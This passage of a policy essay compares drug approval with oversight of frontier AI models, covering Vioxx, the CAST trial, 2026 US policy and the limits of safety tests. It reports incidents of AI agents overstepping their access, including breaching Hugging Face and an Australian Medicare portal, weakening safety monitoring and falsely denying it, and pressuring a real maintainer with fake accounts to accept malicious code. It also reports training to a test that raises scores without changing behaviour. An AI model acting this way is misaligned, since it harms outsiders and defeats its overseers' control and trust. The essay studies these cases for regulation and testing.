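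A model can also cause harm before anyone asks for permission to release it. A failed drug on a shelf poses little danger, but a thief who copies an unreleased model's parameters can use it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether some training runs, or the data centres themselves, should need approval. Approval at the point of sale would have come too late to prevent an incident in July 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model acting as an autonomous agent had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test of the agent's hacking ability.

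Finally, a regulator must be able to enforce its decisions. It can fine a domestic company, but it has little power over a developer in another country whose model people can download. A harmful drug mostly hurts the patients who take it, while a model released abroad could help someone attack computers anywhere. An American approval system for AI would therefore depend more on foreign governments than the FDA does.

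Still, Carpenter and Ezell say their argument is not an "impossibility result". Drug regulators didn't start with all these conditions in place either. The 1906 law let the government act against drugs only after they were on sale, and the statistical methods behind modern trials developed alongside the FDA's powers. Regulation also created some of the conditions it now depends on. For example, firms must register experimental drugs, so the FDA knows which ones they are testing. AI regulators could similarly use registration and incident reports to learn what to measure before they get a veto.

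A strict country would not necessarily lose out to laxer ones, either. Europe long had looser drug rules than the United States, then moved towards the American standard. But this took decades, and Congress strengthened the FDA mainly after disasters. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that a gradual approach would be a poor choice if the first serious AI disaster were very hard to recover from.

### The federal review of 2026

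By 2026 the US government had a civilian body for testing models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. On 5 May, Google, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in voluntarily agreeing to give it access to their models before release. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, though it still had no permanent basis in law.

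Some officials wanted a more formal system. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) attributes this to new models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos, that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own. In early May, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, publicly compared the planned system to the FDA. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles reportedly played down the remark inside the administration.

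President Donald Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May, and the White House had already invited the heads of the leading AI companies. Trump postponed the signing that day, saying the order "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks had each spoken to him shortly before. Under the leaked draft, the government would have asked companies for 90 days' access to certain models before launch. Companies could have refused, and the draft ruled out mandatory licensing, so the order would not have created anything like an FDA.

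Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days to design secret tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The revised order kept the clause against mandatory licensing.

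The White House continued to reject Hassett's comparison. On 5 July, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that Sriram Krishnan, the departing AI adviser, had ruled out formal licensing. Later that month, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) noted that it was still unclear how the review would work, which models it would cover and whether companies could really decline.

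The administration finished the framework by its August deadline but didn't publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration would not disclose who had seen the document or when companies would start using it. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that officials would discuss the framework with companies on 4 August. On 10 September, CBS News found that the White House had still not released it, and it remained unpublished in mid-October.

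*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework exempted open-source and open-weight models, according to three people familiar with it. These models were less capable than the best American ones, so the exemption may matter little at first. But developers can't recall them after release, which makes testing them beforehand more important. The exemption is like having the FDA review only the drugs that it could later remove from pharmacies. It will become harder to defend if open-weight models gain the hacking abilities that prompted the order.

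The federal review therefore has little in common with drug approval.

| | FDA drug approval | Federal review of AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | The company runs trials and FDA staff analyse the results | Government agencies run secret tests of hacking ability |
| Who can refuse? | The FDA | Officially, nobody |
| What is public? | The rules and the analysis behind approvals | Neither the framework nor the tests |
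| Who can appeal? | Companies can challenge decisions in court | The order gives nobody a right to enforce against the government |

The review may be less voluntary than it looks. Mondaq points out that a company that declined it could attract scrutiny on national security grounds and damage its reputation. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the review a "de facto" licensing system. If that is right, companies face some of the pressure of a licence, but have no public criteria to meet and no formal refusal to challenge in court.

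Görgen objects mainly to the choice of tester. An intelligence agency can study a model's abilities in secret before the public knows about them, and its duty is to protect the United States rather than users elsewhere. The NSA has expertise in hacking, and publishing test details could help attackers, so there is a reasonable case for involving it. But these reasons don't explain why the rules themselves must be secret. Secret testing also loses much of what the AI Now Institute values in drug regulation, because outside researchers can't see the tests or learn from them.

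### From voluntary promises to proposed laws

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-page accord. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes its four layers of control: companies should monitor their models for dangers, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an independent evaluator to check it again, and have a board committee oversee the results. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no legal force, sets no penalties and names no agency to supervise it. The companies can also choose their own evaluators, whereas a drug company can't choose who reviews its application.

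On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report would be due in early February 2027.

Members of Congress have proposed stronger measures. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported on a plan from two progressives that included a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful system, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. However, the bill as written covers systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, so it would probably not have covered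 the Hugging Face breach, which began in an internal test of an unreleased model.

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, is much closer to approval regulation. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to submit covered models to the NSA before release and again after substantial modifications, along with information about training and safety tests. The NSA would look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before deployment.

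The NSA would have 30 days to examine a model, possibly extended by another 30. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This would protect developers from an agency that delays indefinitely, but an understaffed agency would let models through without examining them. The 1938 drug law had a similar weakness, which Congress removed in 1962.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). That is well short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto. As of 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) expected new attempts at regulation but continued resistance from Trump. The United States still had no law requiring government approval of a frontier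 model.

### The case against approval, and the replies

Critics point out that drug trials take years, while AI companies replace their models within months. A frontier model that went through trials of that length would be obsolete before its release. This is a good argument against copying the FDA's timetable, but an approval process can be shorter. The American AI Security Act would limit reviews to 60 days. However, a short review can only find dangers that appear quickly. It might reveal that a model can write malicious code, but not how a year of conversations with it affects a lonely teenager.

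The variety of uses is a more serious problem. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* questions what it would mean to prove a model safe before release. A regulator could not test every use of a general-purpose model, but it could test for a few severe dangers and leave the rest to the agencies that supervise particular fields. Gottheimer and Lawler's bill does roughly this. Approval would then mean only that the reviewers had found no unacceptable risk of certain catastrophes, and companies would have to be stopped from advertising it as a general guarantee of safety.

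The same essay argues that requiring approval for software that produces speech may violate the First Amendment, which restricts the US government's power to block speech in advance. The AI Now Institute also treats this as an open legal question, and suggests that regulating sales may be safer than regulating marketing. The essay recommends voluntary testing, shared standards and early access for cybersecurity defenders instead. But Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* argues that AI companies have already broken voluntary commitments.

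Approval could also protect the largest companies from competition. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that firms may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep rivals out, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Stein and Dunlop's lighter rules for small companies would reduce this risk, but they would work less well if a small company could fine-tune a powerful open-weight model into something dangerous.

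The earlier calculation for drugs assumed that waiting would settle whether the product was harmful. A month of testing won't settle that for an AI model, so the calculation also needs *d*, the probability that the review catches a real danger and prevents the harm. If *q* is still the probability of harm, *H* is its size and *B* is the benefit people lose when a safe model arrives a month late, the review is worth the delay when *qdH* is greater than (1 − *q*)*B*.

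If one model in 100 is dangerous and review always catches it, a month's delay is worthwhile only when the harm from a dangerous model is more than 99 times the benefit of having a safe one for that month. If review catches one danger in ten, the harm must be more than 990 times the benefit. Supporters of licensing often have harms in mind that are large enough to exceed both thresholds. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that compensation works for a chemical plant explosion but not for a catastrophe that nobody could pay for afterwards. For smaller harms, the case for licensing depends much more on *d*, the chance that review catches a danger. Carpenter and Ezell consider the lack of established warning signs for catastrophic risk perhaps the greatest obstacle to approval regulation.

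## Vioxx: finding harm after a product is on sale

Vioxx was a painkiller that the drug company Merck sold from 1999 to 2004, mainly for arthritis. More than 80 million people took it before Merck withdrew it for causing heart attacks and strokes. The FDA had reviewed Vioxx under all the rules that Congress added after thalidomide, but nobody saw the danger in the trials before approval.

### VIGOR and the missing heart attacks

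Ordinary anti-inflammatory painkillers, such as ibuprofen and naproxen, block two related enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves pain and swelling, but blocking COX-1 can damage the stomach. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) cites an estimate that stomach and bowel damage from these drugs killed 16,500 Americans a year. Vioxx (rofecoxib) blocks COX-2 and mostly spares COX-1, so it promised the same relief with fewer ulcers.

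The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999 after a six-month priority review. According to *Statement of Sandra Kweder, M.D.* (Kweder, 2004), the Senate testimony of a senior FDA official, about 5,000 patients had taken the drug in trials by then, with no increase in heart attacks or strokes. Doctors who examined patients' stomachs with a camera had found fewer ulcers with Vioxx than with ibuprofen. Merck was already running a larger trial, called VIGOR, to learn whether fewer ulcers also meant fewer serious stomach problems.

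In VIGOR, Bombardier and colleagues randomly assigned 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis to take either naproxen or Vioxx, with the Vioxx given at twice the maximum dose the FDA had approved for long-term use. Over a median of nine months, 121 patients on naproxen and 56 on Vioxx had a confirmed ulcer, bleed or similar event. But 0.4 percent of the Vioxx group had heart attacks, against 0.1 percent of the naproxen group. Bombardier and colleagues presented this as a lower risk on naproxen, with a relative risk of 0.2, which means heart attacks were more than four times as common on Vioxx.

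VIGOR had no placebo group, because people with rheumatoid arthritis would have had to go without pain relief for months. The trial alone therefore couldn't show whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. Merck said that naproxen was protecting the heart. This explanation had some basis, since naproxen, like aspirin, makes blood less likely to clot. But if Vioxx had no effect on the heart, naproxen must have prevented about four out of five heart attacks.

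Research had also given a reason to suspect Vioxx. In 1999 the pharmacologist Garret FitzGerald and his colleagues reported that it suppressed a substance that helps keep blood from clotting. In an article printed alongside Topol's *Failing the Public Health* (2004), FitzGerald explained that drugs of this type do not affect an opposing substance that promotes clots.

The published figures were also incomplete. The *New England Journal of Medicine* had printed the VIGOR article, and in 2001 its editors learned of three more heart attacks among patients on Vioxx. They assumed that the authors had found out too late to include them. Then lawyers suing Merck obtained a company memo from July 2000. *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) concluded from the memo that at least two of the authors had known about the three heart attacks four and a half months before publication.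 The full count was 20 heart attacks on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen, a relative risk of 5 (95 percent confidence interval 1.7 to 20).

Adding the three cases raises the relative risk only from 4.25 to 5, but it weakens a reassuring claim in the article. Bombardier and colleagues had reported that 38 percent of the heart attacks occurred among the 4 percent of patients whose medical history meant they should have been taking aspirin, and that the difference between the drugs was not significant among the other patients. All three omitted patients were in this second group.

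Merck replied that the three heart attacks had happened after the trial's cut-off date, according to CMAJ, a Canadian medical journal. Krumholz and colleagues, who had taken part in the litigation, pointed out that the trial kept counting stomach events for a month after it stopped counting heart events. Merck also said it had told the FDA in 2000 about the heart attacks, according to ABC News' *Doctors Upset Over Latest Vioxx Revelation*.

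The FDA's outside advisers discussed the heart risk in February 2001, and in April 2002 the agency added it to the label, though not to the "Warnings" section. In *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH* (Graham, 2004), an FDA safety scientist who spoke at the same Senate hearing as Kweder said the new label had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose. Topol, a cardiologist, had called in August 2001 for a trial in people with heart disease, many of whom also had arthritis, but nobody ran one. He thought it would have cost a fraction of the more than $100 million a year that Merck was spending on advertising Vioxx to consumers.

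### The withdrawal and the number of victims

The decisive evidence came from APPROVe, a trial Merck ran to find out whether Vioxx could stop polyps from growing back in the bowel. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reports that 46 of the 1,287 patients on a standard dose of Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or other clotting event, compared with 26 of the 1,299 on a placebo. After adjusting for time in the trial, the risk was 1.92 times as high on Vioxx. The difference became apparent only after 18 months. The safety board halted the trial, and Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004.

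Topol called this discovery happenstance. Kweder credited the FDA, which had insisted that Merck monitor heart risks in its long-term trials. Both accounts have some merit. The investigators checked carefully for heart attacks partly because of VIGOR, but their trial excluded people with heart disease, who were probably in the most danger.

Graham had been studying the question another way, using the records of Kaiser Permanente, a large health provider in California. *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005) compares 8,143 patients who had serious heart disease with similar patients who did not. The odds of serious heart disease were 3.58 times as high on high-dose Vioxx as on celecoxib, a rival COX-2 drug. They were 1.47 times as high on the standard dose, although that result was not quite statistically significant. The study also found that naproxen did not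 protect against heart disease.

Graham estimated from an early version of this study that Vioxx had caused nearly 28,000 heart attacks and sudden deaths in the United States. Applying the higher risks from Merck's two trials gave 88,000 to 139,000 cases, and Graham thought that 30 to 40 percent of those patients had died. The Los Angeles Times (2004) calculated this as 26,000 to 55,600 deaths and reported that Graham's superior at the FDA disputed the estimates. The death toll is the least certain estimate because, in each of Merck's trials, death rates were similar for patients who took Vioxx and those who did not.

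*Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* estimates that Vioxx may have caused 1.3 million heart attacks, strokes and similar events worldwide. The estimate comes from multiplying the excess of 16 cases per 1,000 patients in the polyp trial by 80 million users. But the trial was meant to last three years, and many of the 80 million must have taken Vioxx for only a few weeks, so the true number is probably much lower.

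### What Congress changed in 2007

Graham blamed the FDA's structure. The office that had approved Vioxx also decided whether to act against it, while Graham's drug-safety office had no regulatory power. Graham said managers had pressed him to change his conclusions about the high dose. Kweder said colleagues had raised scientific concerns and Graham had revised the conclusions voluntarily.

Graham also objected to the FDA's standard of proof. Demanding 95 percent certainty that a drug works before approving it protects patients, but he argued that demanding the same certainty of harm after approval can keep a drug on sale when it is probably harmful. He compared this to leaving your umbrella at home when there is an 80 percent chance of rain.

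Congress responded with the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007. The act let the FDA order a company to run a new study after approval, change a label or adopt a plan for controlling a drug's risks. It also required companies to publish the results of more of their trials. Congress did not create a separate safety body with its own powers, though according to Graham, an expert panel had recommended one in the 1970s.

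The law also required the FDA to arrange access to the medical data of 100 million patients by 2012. The resulting system is called Sentinel. Insurers and health providers keep their own records in a common format. If the FDA wants to know whether people who start a new painkiller have more heart attacks than people who start an old one, it sends the same program to each organisation. They run it and send back totals rather than patients' files. The FDA can check a drug that no doctor has suspected, but someone there still has to think of the question.

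Follow-up studies are less dependable because a company already selling its drug has little to gain from finishing a study that might hurt sales. This helps explain why, after five years, companies had not fulfilled most of their study commitments for drugs approved in 2008.

### The rule of three

Suppose a drug causes liver failure in a proportion *p* of patients, and *n* patients take it in a trial. If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with a clean trial, statisticians set this chance to 5 percent:

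(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This is called the "rule of three". If nothing goes wrong in *n* cases, we can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*.

For a trial of 3,000 patients, the upper bound is one in 1,000. If 10 million people then took the drug, it could still harm up to 10,000 of them.

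The same arithmetic applies to testing AI. After 10,000 clean runs, the upper bound is 3 in 10,000. At 100 million uses a day, there could be as many as 30,000 dangerous results daily. To lower that limit to one a day, a developer would need 300 million clean runs.

These calculations rest on several assumptions:

- The tests are a random sample of what users will do.
- Every run has the same chance of failure, and one failure doesn't make another more likely.
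- The testers recognise a harmful result when they see one.
- The model on sale is the model they tested.

Drug trials don't fully meet these conditions either. VIGOR, for example, excluded anyone who'd had a heart attack in the previous year. But attackers deliberately look for ways to make AI models fail, which patients don't do with drugs.

If one request in a billion defeats a model's safeguards, a developer who tries 10,000 random requests will almost certainly miss it. At 100 million uses a day, ordinary users would send it by chance about once every ten days. An attacker who finds it can send it a thousand times in an afternoon and publish it for others to copy. The rate of harm then depends on how hard people search for the weakness, which random tests don't measure.

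The early Vioxx trials had a different problem, because heart attacks are common. In the polyp trial, patients had 0.78 clotting events per 100 patient-years on the placebo and 1.50 on Vioxx. At those rates, a six-month trial with 1,000 patients in each group would produce about four events on the placebo and seven or eight on Vioxx. Chance alone often produces a gap that size. To detect an increase in a common harm, researchers need a comparison group and must follow many patients for a long time.

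### Finding a signal in voluntary reports

Once a drug is on sale, doctors and patients can report suspected side effects to the FDA. The reports don't include how many people took the drug without trouble, so nobody can calculate a rate of harm from them. Analysts instead compare the drug's reports with those for other drugs in the same database.

| | Reports of liver failure | Other reports | All reports |
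|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Liver failure makes up 3 percent of the reports about the new drug and 0.5 percent of the reports about other drugs. The proportional reporting ratio is 3 divided by 0.5, or 6. A common rule of thumb is to investigate when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and a statistical test suggests that the excess isn't chance. A high ratio doesn't prove that the drug is responsible, because news coverage may have led people to send in more reports.

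*Early Identification* cites an estimate that more than 90 percent of serious drug reactions go unreported. If people fail to report nine out of ten reactions of every kind, all the numbers in the table shrink by the same factor, so the ratio is still 6.

Doctors mostly report harms that they suspect a medicine caused. A doctor will ask about new medicines when a healthy 30-year-old's liver fails, but is less likely to when a 70-year-old with arthritis has a heart attack, which has plenty of other explanations. Suppose heart attacks made up 6 percent of reports about a painkiller and 4 percent of reports about other drugs. The ratio would be 1.5, too low to attract attention even if the painkiller was causing thousands of heart attacks.

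Medical records can fill some of this gap because they also cover people who took the drug and stayed well. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* uses the Vioxx case to test such records as a supplement to voluntary reports.

### Incident reports for AI

The United States has no national system like this for AI. As Carpenter and Ezell note, the government's National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee called for one in 2023, with the FDA's database as a reference point. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, wrote in November 2026 that several bills in Congress would require measures such as incident reporting, but that none had become law. Some states and the European Union have gone further.

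California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives frontier developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state, or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. American drug companies also get 15 days to report a serious and unexpected side effect. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. The law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will add annual audits in 2028.

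The EU AI Act requires the makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) explains that the Act presumes a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Act's separate rules for high-risk uses of AI generally allow up to 15 days to report an incident, and less if somebody has died.

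A reporting deadline only helps if the incident meets the law's definition. California's definition covers catastrophic harm, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It also covers deaths or injuries resulting from the theft of a model's parameters or from loss of control over a model. A developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Bad medical advice to one patient would normally fall outside the definition.

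In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

If OpenAI noticed the breach at the time, a duty to tell the victim within 72 hours would have shortened the delay from months to days. The American laws don't clearly impose such a duty. The breach probably didn't meet California's definition because its direct effects were minor, and even if it had, the report would have gone to officials in California rather than Australia.

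Companies can also publish incidents voluntarily. By 16 October, OpenAI had described 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). On 20 October, OpenAI described two more, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

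Other developers can use these accounts to look for the same faults in their own systems, much as software companies learn from published security flaws. But OpenAI chose which cases to publish, and nobody outside the company can tell whether 19 is a lot. Readers could learn from the 20 heart attacks in VIGOR because they could find out that 4,047 people had taken Vioxx and that there were only 4 heart attacks in a group of almost the same size.

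### What an AI incident report lacks

A useful report about Vioxx had to name the drug and the dose. A report about an AI model needs to give the exact version, any fine-tuning, the instructions its developer or customer gave it, and the tools it could use. Without these details, an investigator may not be able to reproduce the failure.

Companies also replace their models before many reports can accumulate. Suppose people use a model 100 million times a day and one use in 10 million causes serious harm. That makes ten cases a day, or 300 a month. If people report one case in a hundred, the regulator will have three reports after a month, which only just reaches the usual minimum for a signal. If the company then releases a new version, the count restarts at zero. The regulator could combine the reports from both versions, but if only one version has the fault, the other will dilute the signal.

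The harder problem is that AI use is private. Graham could connect Vioxx with heart attacks because Kaiser held both prescription and hospital records. Chatbot companies hold the conversations but not the medical records, so if a depressed teenager attempts suicide after months of talking to a chatbot, the company may never learn of the attempt, and the doctor may never learn of the conversations. Depression, like heart disease, is also common enough that a single case proves little.

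Giving officials access to everyone's conversations would solve part of this problem, but the loss of privacy would be unacceptable. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring training does, and that the law in this area is less developed than the technology.

A regulator could borrow Sentinel's method instead, sending each company the same question and receiving only totals. It would have to trust the answers or find a way to check them. Ansari assesses twenty methods of monitoring, verifying and controlling models in use, and finds that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial production, but this holds only if the company running the model cooperates. A regulator has good reason not to assume cooperation, given the three missing heart attacks in VIGOR.

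AI companies could also produce much better evidence themselves by giving an update to a random half of their users and comparing that half's complaints or survey answers with those of the other half. This would supply the comparison group that voluntary reports lack, and the company could reverse a harmful update within hours. Neither the comparison nor the reversal would work for an open-weight model running on somebody's own computer.

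## The heart drugs that improved the test and killed patients

The first Vioxx trials were too small and too short to reveal the drug's effect on the heart. A trial can also mislead by measuring the wrong thing. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that corrected their irregular heartbeats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) then found that patients on two of these drugs died more than twice as often as patients on a placebo.

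### Why doctors treated the heartbeat

A heart attack often damages the heart's muscle and electrical system. The left ventricle, which pumps blood to most of the body, may then contract before it has filled, producing an extra beat that moves too little blood. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* quotes the usual explanation that these extra beats are dangerous because they can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic and often fatal rhythm. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) note in their report on the trial that extra beats were a known risk factor for death after a heart attack, and that doctors often prescribed drugs against them.

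Doctors therefore knew that extra beats predicted death and that the drugs suppressed them, but not whether suppressing them prevented deaths. Studies in the 1970s and 1980s had tried to find out, but were too small to be conclusive, according to Wiki Journal Club. A portable monitor can count extra beats in a day, while comparing death rates takes hundreds of patients and many months. The beats became a surrogate endpoint for survival. *How to Assess* discusses an analysis by Holman, who sees the episode as a case of massive sponsorship bias, in which the drug industry's financial interests helped shape what doctors believed.

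### The trial

CAST began enrolling patients in June 1987. They had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. According to Veeva's registry entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, patients and doctors knew which drug was being used in the first phase. Only patients for whom a drug seemed to work entered the main trial, which randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo without telling them or their doctors which.

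The researchers had planned to enroll 4,400 patients, but in April 1989 they stopped giving two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many of the patients taking them were dying. According to the final count in NEJM Journal Watch, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs (8.3 percent) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (3.5 percent). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

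The third drug, moricizine, continued in a second trial, CAST-II. The researchers changed the entry rules to find patients more likely to have serious arrhythmias, according to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992). They stopped that trial early in August 1991, again because of excess deaths.

Doctors would have had trouble noticing any of this in their own patients. The abstract in the Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* reports no difference between the groups in non-fatal problems such as fainting, heart failure and repeat heart attacks. A doctor would have seen a steadier heartbeat and no increase in warning signs, and could easily have blamed a death on the patient's original heart attack.

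### Why the surrogate failed

A measurement can predict an outcome without causing it. Smokers' yellow fingers predict lung cancer, but scrubbing them doesn't prevent it. Extra heartbeats may similarly have been a sign of a badly damaged heart. If so, suppressing them would have left the damage in place.

That would explain why the drugs didn't help, but not why they killed people. The 1991 report said the mechanism was unknown. A later review, *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, attributes the deaths to scarring and poor blood supply in the patients' hearts. Both conditions were common in CAST because few patients had undergone surgery to restore blood flow. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors then overcorrected by avoiding flecainide in patients with quite different heart conditions that CAST hadn't studied.

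In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for a valid surrogate. Once you know a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment they received should not help you predict the outcome. The treatment's whole effect on the outcome has to pass through the surrogate. If extra beats had met this criterion, two otherwise similar patients with the same low count would have been equally likely to survive, whether or not a drug had produced that count. In CAST, the patients on the drugs had fewer extra beats but worse survival, so the drugs must have affected survival by another route.

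Even a surrogate that meets Prentice's criterion may not predict which new treatments will help. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) proves this for tests of AI products, using theory from clinical trials. Suppose one drug helps diabetics entirely by lowering their blood sugar, and another harms people with low blood sugar entirely by lowering it further. Blood sugar accounts for the whole effect of both drugs, but lowering it helps only the diabetics. To trust a surrogate for a new drug, a regulator needs a series of earlier trials in which the treatments that improved the surrogate more also improved the outcome more, and the new drug has to be similar enough to the ones in those trials.

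The amount of HIV in a patient's blood has worked well as a surrogate. The virus causes the disease, the drugs act by stopping it from multiplying, and trials of several drugs linked larger drops in the amount of virus to fewer cases of AIDS and fewer deaths. Since the late 1990s the FDA has accepted this measurement as a basis for approving HIV drugs. Companies still have to look for side effects, because a drug could suppress the virus but also damage the liver.

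Many surrogates have a weaker record. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026) notes that many drugs with accelerated approval don't win full approval after trials that measure the real outcome. It also warns that an AI model's prediction of a patient's outcome can be accurate without being a valid surrogate.

### What AI safety tests stand in for

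Many AI safety tests are benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to score models. For example, a developer might count how often a model refuses dangerous requests. The score stands in for the harm the model will cause or enable once people use it.

Kaur (2026), who works at a security company's research lab, compares AI evaluations to surrogate endpoints in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Kaur argues that a test supports a claim about real harm only if it predicts that harm where people will use the model. Few benchmarks come with evidence that they do this. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found significant shortcomings in their statistics and in how they relate to the world.

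Some scores can improve while users become worse off. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports an example from Anthropic's advice to other developers. A model that refuses every question about suicide could do well on a test of refusals but would fail to direct a person in crisis to human help. This is the AI case closest to CAST, because the same change raises the score and does the harm.

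Developers can also train a model on cases like those in a test. In *Teaching Claude Why*, published in May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic did this with older Claude models. Scores on that test improved, but results of separate audits did not. Other training carried over to very different situations. When the researchers taught a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. We therefore can't tell from a good score on one test whether the training changed the model's behaviour in general or only on cases like those in the test.

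### The attack on a real programmer

In a July 2026 exercise, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to hack a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI had left internet access on, and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

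In October AISI published a study of the incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers replayed the situation in a simulation, adding more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They measured whether the model went on with the attack and, separately, how it answered when asked about it. With about four added pieces of evidence, the model usually answered that attacking would be harmful and outside the rules, but even with 16 it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

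The extra evidence improved the answers without reducing the attacks, so the answers were a poor surrogate for the behaviour. Five of the other six models in this experiment also frequently attacked in situations where they had answered that attacking would harm real people. A developer could easily have used such answers as a safety test, because asking a model whether an action is wrong takes much less time than watching it work for hours.

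AISI then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how often they would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The researchers also read the models' written reasoning to find out why they had stopped in the other runs.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
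| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
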